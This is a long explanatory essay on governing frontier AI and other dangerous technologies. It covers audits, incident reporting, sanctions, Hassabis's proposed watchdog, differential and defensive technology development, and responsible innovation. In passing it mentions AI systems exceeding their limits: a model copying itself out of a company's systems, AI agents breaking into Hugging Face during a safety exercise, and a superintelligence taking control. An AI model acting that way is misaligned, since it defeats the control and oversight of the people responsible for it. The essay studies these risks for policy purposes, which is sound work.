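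The World Internet Conference suggests first reviewing developers' commitments and records, then testing how their systems behave, then using technical checks such as hardware that can prove what it has been running. Reviewing records can reveal that a company skipped a test, and repeating a test can reveal that the company misreported the result. Only the technical checks have much chance of finding a training run that the company never declared. They are also the least developed, and the conference lists them as something to explore.

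### Laws and promises in the United States

American states have begun to give some of this work a legal basis. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn about dangers. Illinois also has a law on audits.

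The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord that has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

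An external auditor could still help under these terms, because directors who receive a bad report in writing can't later claim ignorance. But a company can leave the accord when it becomes inconvenient, and the accord doesn't bind companies that never signed it. A state law avoids both problems for any developer that does business in the state, although it can do little about a laboratory in another country.

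### Reporting accidents

An incident-reporting system collects reports from developers, customers and employees. Someone then has to decide whether to warn others and whether the event is serious enough to involve other governments. In the simplest case, a company that discovers a trick for bypassing its model's safeguards warns other companies before criminals try it on their models.

Reporting an accident is embarrassing and may be expensive. A company that reports one may attract lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Governments have a similar problem. A report through the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, may reveal what a country's systems can do.

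Public databases fill part of the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) cites OECD figures showing that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of that rise must come from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it. The count also leaves out anything companies kept quiet, including near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn.

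Other industries have made reporting more routine. International health rules require countries to notify others of certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators use a common scale for accidents, so nobody has to debate what counts as "serious" during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear leaks, because an AI failure might begin as a computer break-in and end as a safety problem in a biology laboratory.

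### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. Its researchers used public information to grade each country on 22 indicators and found that countries had generally made more progress on writing rules than on testing systems or dealing with accidents.

| Arrangement | Countries, out of 24, where it is relatively stable |
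|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared testing methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limiting what deployed systems are able to do | 5 |

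High-income countries scored better overall, and they made up 13 of the 24 countries studied, while only three were lower-middle or low-income. The world as a whole is therefore probably less prepared than the table suggests. The grades also measure whether arrangements are publicly visible, not whether they work, so a country with a well-drafted reporting law that everyone ignores could score higher than one whose officials and engineers speak privately by phone. The study also left out military AI, the area where governments publish least.

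Still, the pattern is plausible. Officials can write a standard or attend a summit at little expense. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and computers, and a joint emergency exercise needs several governments willing to reveal their weaknesses to each other. The pattern counts somewhat against the INSEAD argument that agreeing on goals is most of the difficulty, because more than half of these countries already take part in international mechanisms, but far fewer have built the means to act on what they discuss there.

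### Responding to a breach

Once inspectors find a violation, governments have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, what to demand and what to do if the violator refuses. These decisions determine whether the earlier checks have any effect on behaviour.

Take the government described earlier that puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. It values a world without superintelligence at 0.5 and expects 0.9 from breaking a ban and building one. Now suppose that inspectors have a probability *p* of catching it in time to stop the project, and that being caught leaves it with a payoff of *c*. It will keep to the ban if

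(1 − *p*) × 0.9 + *p* × *c* < 0.5.

If sanctions reduce *c* to 0.2, inspectors need to catch more than 57 per cent of violations. If sanctions are weaker and *c* is 0.4, they need to catch more than 80 per cent. If the only consequence is that the government has to stop, *c* is 0.5, and even near-certain detection isn't enough, because a government caught cheating is no worse off than if it had complied, and it might not be caught. These numbers are invented, but in general, inspectors have to catch more violations when penalties are weaker.

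Countries can impose penalties without a world court. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might refuse AI products from places that a governance organisation has not certified, much as they refuse flights from places that fail aviation standards. Access to chips could also depend on compliance. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force follow its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. These methods are weakest against a large country with its own chips and customers, and governments may hesitate to punish an important trading partner on uncertain evidence.

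### Preparing for failure

A developer can also follow every rule and still lose control of a system. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies have concentrated on preventing accidents and neglected how everyone should respond together after one. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe danger signs that oblige the company to add safeguards or withhold a model. But each policy covers only that company's decisions and addresses one type of hazard at a time. A cloud provider or regulator couldn't learn from them what would happen if, for example, a model copied itself out of a company's systems but failed to improve itself further.

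Companies have little incentive to fill this gap. Everyone benefits when an accident does less harm, but the company that slows its work or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the expense. Vague plans also leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and rivals.

Mengesha supports the argument with experiments in which players could prevent a simulated climate catastrophe by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows where the equivalent threshold lies for AI. People playing for small sums differ greatly from governments and technology companies, but the same reasoning applies. A company that doubts its caution will make the difference has less reason to be cautious.

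The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that says what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
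4. The panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The third step could reveal problems that no single plan would show. For example, a developer might be counting on its cloud provider to cut off a runaway system, while the provider is waiting for the developer's instructions. Companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computers. Companies that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

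No one has tried the registry, and Mengesha lists several ways it could go wrong. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, perhaps under pressure from the companies. Organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or treat filing a plan as enough preparation. The registry would also address only part of the problem in the experiments, because companies would learn what others intend to do but not how much caution is enough.

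Publishing plans could make companies less careful. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower some required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. If several companies filed plans like that, each would know that one careless rival could release all the others from their promises. A regulator would at least see this in advance and could object.

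A small version of the registry would be cheap because it needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha thinks worldwide coordination is unrealistic for now and would start within one country, or between two friendly ones, using procedures that others could join later. This makes the registry one of the few proposals that need neither shared values nor a treaty.

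### Sharing the benefits

An institution that shares benefits has to find out what its members need and decide which members get access to which systems and on what terms. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in poor countries. An AI collaborative could buy access from developers in a similar way and offer it only to countries that accept safety rules. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund takes a related approach by helping poorer countries pay for compliance. In the race model, a government that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to cut corners on safety.

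However, the most useful systems are often the most dangerous to share. A model that finds weaknesses in a power station's software can help engineers repair them or attackers exploit them. The collaborative could keep the model on its own computers and answer members' requests. This is safer than handing over copies, but someone might still steal the model or use its answers to build an imitation. Access may also do little for people without reliable electricity, internet connections or training. Ho and colleagues doubt that a collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of aid would.

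Shared access would work best as an incentive for countries that have no frontier AI of their own. The United States and China already have it, so they would need some other reason to join. China has been more active than the United States in courting other countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair development.

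### Who should judge the companies' models

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American body that would do several of these jobs. He was then head of Google DeepMind and has since stepped down to work on such questions. He thought AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away, so he wanted the body to start work within months.

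Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that AI companies would begin by voluntarily sharing new models up to 30 days before release. Evaluation would later become mandatory, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

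The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that concern national security. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that a set of benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. Unlike limits based on computing power, benchmarks would still cover a model that became dangerous through better training methods. But a developer would have to build the model before anyone knew whether the rules applied to it.

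Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that rivals praised the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on the ethics of AI, was less impressed. She argued that the plan would give companies too much influence over how the body was organised, financed and run. In her view, firms that profit from selling AI should not be the only ones to assess its risks, or to decide how much risk everyone else must accept. She had similar doubts about embedded evaluators, the independent assessors who would work inside AI companies, because nobody had explained who would choose them. She also asked whether competition law would allow rival companies to agree to slow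 down. She proposed instead an independent public institution with enough money and talent to monitor the market.

The comparison with FINRA gives her some support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites an analysis that identified at least 13 brokerages whose records of complaints and regulatory trouble should have earned them a warning label. An AI body might be just as lenient, and the consequences could be much worse than investors losing their savings.

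Defenders of the plan reply that only the developers have the access and expertise that testing requires. According to SiliconANGLE, Hassabis wanted the private sector to provide most of the computers and technical staff, under a board of independent experts and open-source representatives. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, quoted in Barbara Kellerman's *AI*, said the main point was speed, and that self-regulation was the most likely way to get a well-funded, competent safety team without waiting years.

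The claim about expertise is partly right. The European Commission's evaluation unit is small, and Ramos herself says that assessing a frontier model in 30 days would take massive public expertise. But Britain's institute already assesses frontier models inside a government, so public employees can learn to do it.

The need for access to models is a weaker reason to let companies judge themselves, because a law can require companies to give outsiders that access. Ho and colleagues note that outsiders can write and run many safety tests with the same kind of access as paying customers. Research into a model's internal workings needs deeper access, but often not to the newest and most secret models. Companies could therefore lend machines, models and specialists to a public body that chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass.

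Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a similar view. It calls the offer obviously self-serving but recommends that governments accept it and add enforcement. FINRA works under a regulator that can reject its rules and overturn its decisions, and an AI body would need one too. Axios reports that the Trump administration has publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI", so the regulator, which would answer Ramos's objection, may be the hardest part of the plan to get.

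Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would cooperate closely with other democracies, presumably because a global one would take too long. Even with a strong regulator behind it, the organisation would have no authority over Chinese developers. If China's new organisation writes its own standards, a model could pass one side's tests and fail the other's, and each government would have a reason to trust only the results it liked.

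## Steering innovation toward protection

Differential technology development tries to put protection in place before the danger arrives. It takes advantage of protection that a country can adopt without a treaty. A country that filters the air in its schools or repairs the software in its power stations is safer whatever its rivals build. An American hospital can secure its computers against attacks that use a Chinese company's models, even though an American regulator cannot test those models.

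### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some hazards, such as ozone-depleting chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the hazard is a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and in what order, than over whether they are developed at all. Bostrom therefore advised them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that would mean having vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before anyone has better biological weapons.

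In *Differential Technology Development*, Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg discusses the technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, as long as research continues. If so, no ban will last for ever, but people can still affect the order in which capabilities arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Many inventions also lie unused for years until somebody invests in them, so a funder can sometimes change the order by paying for one of them.

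Sandberg also reviewed past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that they worked best when the equipment was large, expensive and visible, when few people wanted the technology, or when a single authority could decide. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. American controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy. None of the bans was fully effective, but researchers and businesses obey bans more readily than criminals do, so a ban may still provide some extra time.

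### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into three kinds. A safety technology changes the hazardous technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does by reducing a coal power station's carbon dioxide emissions. A defensive technology leaves the hazard as it is and protects people from it, as a sea wall does. A substitute provides the same benefit in a less dangerous way, as solar panels do.

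The same division works for other hazards.

| Kind | Climate change | Engineered viruses | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Carbon capture | DNA-making machines that refuse dangerous sequences | Training that makes a model refuse to help attackers |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines and air filters | Tools that find and repair flaws in software |
| Substitute | Solar and wind power | Experiments on a harmless virus carrying one protein from a dangerous one | Specialised tools in place of systems that act on their own |

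Safety technologies and substitutes work only if the person using the dangerous technology cooperates. A careful biologist will use a DNA synthesiser that screens orders, but a terrorist will look for one that doesn't. Nobody who wants a biological weapon will accept a harmless virus as a substitute. Both are therefore better at preventing accidents and pollution than deliberate attacks. Defensive technologies also work against hostile people, but they have to reach everyone at risk, which may mean billions of people rather than a few hundred laboratories.

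The strategy is useful only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. Their main example is low-emission energy, where foresight was unusually easy because scientists understood the greenhouse effect long before solar panels were cheap. With AI, Collingridge's dilemma applies to protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, because it is hard to build a defence against a harm nobody has seen yet. Sandbrink and colleagues say the strategy gives research funders, regulators and companies options but does not replace other kinds of governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the strategy but keeps the three kinds of technology.

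It may also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques were so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any attempt to separate them would probably fail within a decade. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Matt Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

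Experts may disagree about where a technology belongs in the order of development. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and superintelligence could help defend against other threats, such as self-copying machines. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence consider it the most dangerous technology of all. They could agree with Bostrom that the order of inventions matters and still put superintelligence last.

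### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a more political version of the strategy in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to develop technology quickly, but to favour technologies that make defence easier and do not concentrate power.

Buterin's argument depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes causing harm compared with preventing it. If one person can launch an attack for $1,000 and each potential victim has to spend $1 million to be safe, the balance strongly favours offence. Buterin argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack either live with constant conflict or submit to whoever is strong enough to protect them. Better defences would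 therefore protect political freedom as well as lives.

He illustrates this with a fictional pandemic in 2042. Scientists publish the genetic sequence of a new virus, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment are due within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak is over within two months.

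Together, these measures can shrink an outbreak even if each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters prevent half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying at home prevent 40 per cent of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Governments don't have to identify the person who released the virus or force everyone to follow the rules for this to work.

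Buterin thinks that leaving out any part of the idea causes problems. Decentralised technology without a preference for defence gives everyone better weapons. Slowing all technology down gives up too much and rewards those who cheat secretly. Defence under central control depends on those in charge being competent and well-meaning. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air. On central control, he differs from Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce.

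The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine if the world had fifty years to carry it out, but AI might match human abilities in three years and become superintelligent in another three. Nobody could rebuild the world's hospitals, software and ventilation in that time.

Buterin, the leading advocate of defensive acceleration, proposes adding legal liability. Users of AI systems would pay for the damage they cause, as would the companies that build or host the systems, since many users could not afford to pay. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a laboratory or data centre a financial reason to secure its machines, even if it had no part in building the AI. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to slow dangerous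 development in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week.

Defensive technology is also hard to fund. When an office owner buys air filters, much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building but would otherwise have caught the virus from someone who did. Owners therefore buy fewer filters than would be best for everyone. Private investors can help a little. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive companies after Buterin's first essay on the subject. But when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay, governments usually have to subsidise the product or require people to buy it.

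The researcher Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the task as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including its markets, with differential technology development. This still requires agreement on goals, which protection seemed to make unnecessary, but that agreement is much easier to reach because a government can persuade its own voters to pay for clean air, for example, without having to persuade other governments.

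### Resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend some similar policies, though they take a much calmer view of AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Because nobody can predict which harms will matter most, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. A town defended by a flood barrier, for example, is resilient if it can also evacuate its people and rebuild after the barrier fails.

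Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the protection belongs outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the user wants to advertise a product or steal a password, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. The filter also works on messages from models whose developers took no precautions.

Some advocates of steering innovation toward protection oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI models in the hands of a few trusted companies. Such limits become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build. They also leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, so one failure affects all users. The Basel accord had a similar weakness.

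Resilience has a limit, because a society can recover only from something it survives. It works well against fraud, power cuts and most cyberattacks, but would not help much against a superintelligence that had already taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative, so they give it less weight than Scher and colleagues do. Someone who thinks such a takeover is likely could still support Narayanan and Kapoor's policies to reduce other risks, but would not consider them enough.

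### Whether faster science favours defenders

So far the argument has been for choosing particular technologies. Clancy also considers whether faster science might help defenders automatically, even if nobody chooses.

Defenders can use new discoveries sooner than groups planning mass murder can, because new technologies are usually expensive at first. The United States put about one in a thousand of its workers into building the atomic bomb at the project's peak, and no terrorist group has ever built one. Most people do not want to commit mass murder, so groups that do tend to be small, and they have to hide. Defenders can recruit openly, raise large sums and ask experts around the world for advice.

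Clancy puts this into a simple model. The number of technological capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year. Large organisations, such as governments, can use them at once, while small groups have to wait *T* years. In year *t*, the numbers available are

large organisations: *A* = *A₀*(1 + *g*)^*t*

small groups: *a* = *A₀*(1 + *g*)^(*t*−*T*).

A share *s* of all capabilities is safe or protective and a share *o* is offensive. Large organisations use the safe ones, and only small groups use the offensive ones. The ratio of safe to offensive capability is then

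*sA* / *oa* = (*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*.

The year cancels out, so the ratio stays constant under steady growth. Faster growth raises the ratio because defenders' *T*-year technological lead over attackers then contains more discoveries.

AI may weaken this advantage by giving small groups skills that used to require a large team. Suppose that it gives them a fraction *x* of the newer capabilities. They now have *a* + *x*(*A* − *a*), and the ratio becomes

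(*s*/*o*) / [(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*].

When *x* is 0, this is the same as the earlier formula. When *x* is 1, attackers have everything that defenders have, so the ratio is *s*/*o* regardless of growth. The following figures are for the case where safe and offensive capabilities are equally common and small groups are 20 years behind.

| Share of newer capabilities that AI gives to small groups | Ratio with 1% growth | Ratio with 2% growth |
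|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| Half | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Doubling the growth rate helps defenders much less once AI has given small groups half of the newer capabilities. A shorter delay has a similar effect. If AI cut the delay from 20 years to five, growth would have to rise from 2 to about 8 per cent to keep the ratio at 1.49. In this model, governments would do better to stop small groups from catching up than to speed up science in general.

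The model leaves out government weapons programmes, such as the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that safety laws usually exempt them. The ratio also counts every capability equally. Defenders could have a thousand useful tools to an attacker's one and still lose if none of them worked against the attacker's tool.

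### Whether pausing science would pay

Faster science brings both dangerous and protective discoveries sooner. Clancy examined whether its benefits still outweigh the dangers by comparing ordinary progress with a one-year pause in all science. The pause would delay some gains in income and health, but it would also delay by a year the start of a dangerous period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

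In the simplest version, a parent cares about a child, who is born as the dangerous period begins, and a future grandchild. Without the pause, the family spends one more year in danger. If the extra risk of dying in that year is *d*, the parent expects to lose 2*d* lifetimes, because the grandchild will never be born if the child dies. In return, the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.125 per cent from higher income and 0.261 per cent from better health. The parent should be indifferent when

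2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%,

which makes *d* about 0.2 per cent. Clancy's fuller models put the break-even risk at between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year.

He compared this with results from a forecasting tournament, in which 170 people debated the greatest threats to humanity. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done well at predicting events in the near future.

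| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per year from engineered viruses | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of human extinction per year from engineered viruses | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| How much the long-term future must be worth for a pause to pay, in years of today's global wellbeing | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters put the extra risk of death well below the break-even level, so a pause would do more harm than good if extinction were impossible. Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy everything humanity might do later. Using the specialists' figures, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than a few centuries like the present. That threshold rises to tens of thousands of years with the superforecasters' figures.

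Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right. People who expect catastrophes may be more likely to become specialists in them, and the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. He also thinks it may be too late for a pause to help, because scientists may already have published the dangerous discoveries. Overall, he puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. He admits that the losses in that 6 per cent of cases might outweigh the gains in the rest, but he doesn't trust his model enough to calculate this. The specialists' figures are also uncertain, because the tournament included only 14 biosecurity specialists.

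This estimate has little bearing on the AI pauses that MIRI and others propose, because it covers a one-year halt to all science and only one kind of danger. Clancy left AI out partly because a few large companies, rather than universities, do most of the leading work.

His results are more useful for deciding whether to speed up all technology or only some of it. He expected better science to reduce the danger noticeably, and was surprised by how little difference it made. An extra year of progress would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2 per cent to make up for bringing the dangerous period forward by a year, whereas a year of science has usually cut ordinary death rates by about 0.26 per cent. Vaccines and air filters might do much better than the average discovery, which is a good reason to choose protective research deliberately.

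Clancy adds that if defences eventually catch up, faster science could start the dangerous period sooner but also shorten it. Forecasts by the specialists in the tournament imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity will rise from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then fall to 0.13 per cent by 2100. Clancy cannot tell how much of the fall the specialists credited to better defences.

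### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can also choose who gets a technology first. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. In a defender-first release, the developer initially offers the model only to people who protect important systems, such as the makers of operating systems and the operators of banks and power grids. These defenders try to repair the flaws before attackers get a model that can find them.

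The head start lasts until somebody else builds a similar model and releases it more freely. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's lag suggests it would last six or seven months, or longer if rivals could not learn from the model's answers.

Under Clancy's formula, the value of a six-month lead depends on how fast technology advances. At 2 per cent growth, it improves the ratio by only 1 per cent. If the relevant AI skills doubled every year, it would improve the ratio by 41 per cent, nearly as much as a 20-year lead at 2 per cent growth. A short delay is therefore valuable when the technology is moving fast, provided that defenders can move fast too.

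Defenders often can't fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Somebody has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the first steps, but installation may still be slow at a hospital with one overworked technician and equipment that it can't switch off. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Many of the victims had not installed the patch. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look for the flaw.

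Defenders' success is therefore better measured by how many vulnerable machines they have repaired by the time attackers have a similar model. The number of flaws they find is a poor measure, because a company that reports thousands may have made the world less safe if most are still unrepaired and the list leaks.

The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. Large technology firms are an obvious choice because a repair to their products protects millions of customers. Small hospitals and poorer countries may have to wait, although they are often the easiest targets. An intelligence agency might use the model to secure its own country's networks and keep quiet about the flaws it finds in other countries' networks. Buterin's ideal of decentralised defence fits badly with a private company choosing whom to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting powerful models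 also applies here.

Limiting which customers can use a model does not control what the model does before release. AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, for example. A developer that releases a model to defenders first must therefore also test it securely in-house.

### When protection is not enough

Defenders have to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. If there are ten separate ways to cause a catastrophe and the defence against each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. If nine of the defences instead had a 99.9 per cent chance of holding but the tenth had only a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance would be just under 50 per cent. Spending money on the defences that are easiest to build may therefore achieve very little if a harder one stays weak.

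Supporters can reply that some defences cover many threats. Clean air protects people from any airborne virus, including those that nobody has invented yet. Defenders can also try to contain an attack that they failed to prevent, as in Buterin's pandemic. In the example, each of the ten defences either works perfectly or not at all, but a real society may have several chances to stop an outbreak before it becomes a catastrophe. This reply is weaker if an intelligent opponent looks for a way around each defence in turn.

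Defensive tools can also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for thieves. Even a measure that only protects can make an attack more tempting. An army that has vaccinated its soldiers against a virus can release that virus with less fear. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly because a well-defended country might think it could strike first and survive the response.

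Bostrom regards advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so this exception could justify an arms race. Buterin's rule of choosing tools that are naturally better at protecting than destroying is more helpful. An air filter, for example, is very hard to use as a weapon. Sharing a defence widely also removes much of the temptation to attack, because a vaccine gives an attacker no advantage if the victims have it too.

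Worse, there may be no adequate defence against some technologies. Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, but there may be a black one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

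Nuclear weapons require rare materials and expensive factories, which has kept them out of the hands of individuals. Sandberg notes that nobody could have known beforehand that they would be so hard to make. If people could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, civilisation might have ended once the method became widely known, and better hospitals or shelters would not have saved it.

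Other technologies could cause a catastrophe without terrorists. A new weapon might give such an advantage to whichever country struck first that even governments that wanted peace would be tempted to use it. Or millions of people might each do something slightly harmful that added up to a disaster. In these cases, changing incentives could do more good than building defensive technologies.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and nobody can settle it by examining the technologies already invented. Even if it is true, protective research could still help. A technology without a defence today may have one in twenty years, so the order in which technologies arrive still matters. Sensors that detect a new virus early would be useful even if the vaccine took longer.

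Bostrom thinks that in extreme cases the world might need mass surveillance to stop a single person from causing a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson worries that strong global government would create a single point of failure, and Buterin objects to central control for the same reason. Someone who takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but rejects surveillance is left with the other half of differential technology development, which is delaying the dangerous technology until a defence exists.

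## Building public review into research as it proceeds

Funders who want to delay a dangerous technology and speed up a protective one have to tell the two apart, usually before anyone knows much about either. Responsible innovation means making that judgement repeatedly. Researchers and their funders keep asking what a project could lead to, invite outsiders to ask as well, and change the project if they don't like the answers. They do this while the project is still easy to change, which makes responsible innovation a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma.

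### What responsible innovation involves

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the best-known version of responsible innovation in 2013. They define it as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the ..." (quoted in Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016, *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*). Its four parts are anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

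Suppose a team wants to release mosquitoes with a gene that will spread through the wild population and stop it from carrying malaria.

- Anticipation means working out what might happen, including what nobody intends. The team might write scenarios in which the mosquitoes cross a border or the malaria parasite adapts to them.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and interests. The team might ask a social scientist to sit in on its meetings and question why it prefers altered mosquitoes to bed nets, and who would profit from them.
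- Inclusion means hearing from outsiders while the plans can still change. The team might meet people who live near the release site, doctors who treat malaria and campaigners who oppose the idea.
- Responsiveness means acting on all this. The team might choose a gene that dies out after a few generations, start on an island, or give up the release.

Responsiveness matters most, because a team could do everything else conscientiously and then carry on exactly as before.

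Some versions of responsible innovation begin with fixed values, such as equality or sustainability. *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment* (Stelzer, 2020) describes others in which the participants work out shared goals together. This reverses the order that Evgeniou and Van der Heyden recommend, because people discuss a particular project first and may agree on values later. That makes it easier to begin, but the participants may never agree.

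### The OECD framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, applies similar ideas to governments. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) combines guiding values, foresight, public engagement, adaptable regulation and international cooperation.

Brain implants show how these fit together. A government might start with a general value, such as human rights, and a more specific one, such as the privacy of brain data. Foresight specialists would then work out how employers or the police might want to use that data. Patients and doctors would say which uses they could accept, and might persuade the government to change its list of values. Regulators would allow supervised trials under rules they could revise, and governments would agree on technical standards so that a device approved in one country was acceptable in another. Each step depends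 on the others. Foresight specialists can describe a future in which employers monitor their workers' attention, but people need values to decide whether to prevent it.

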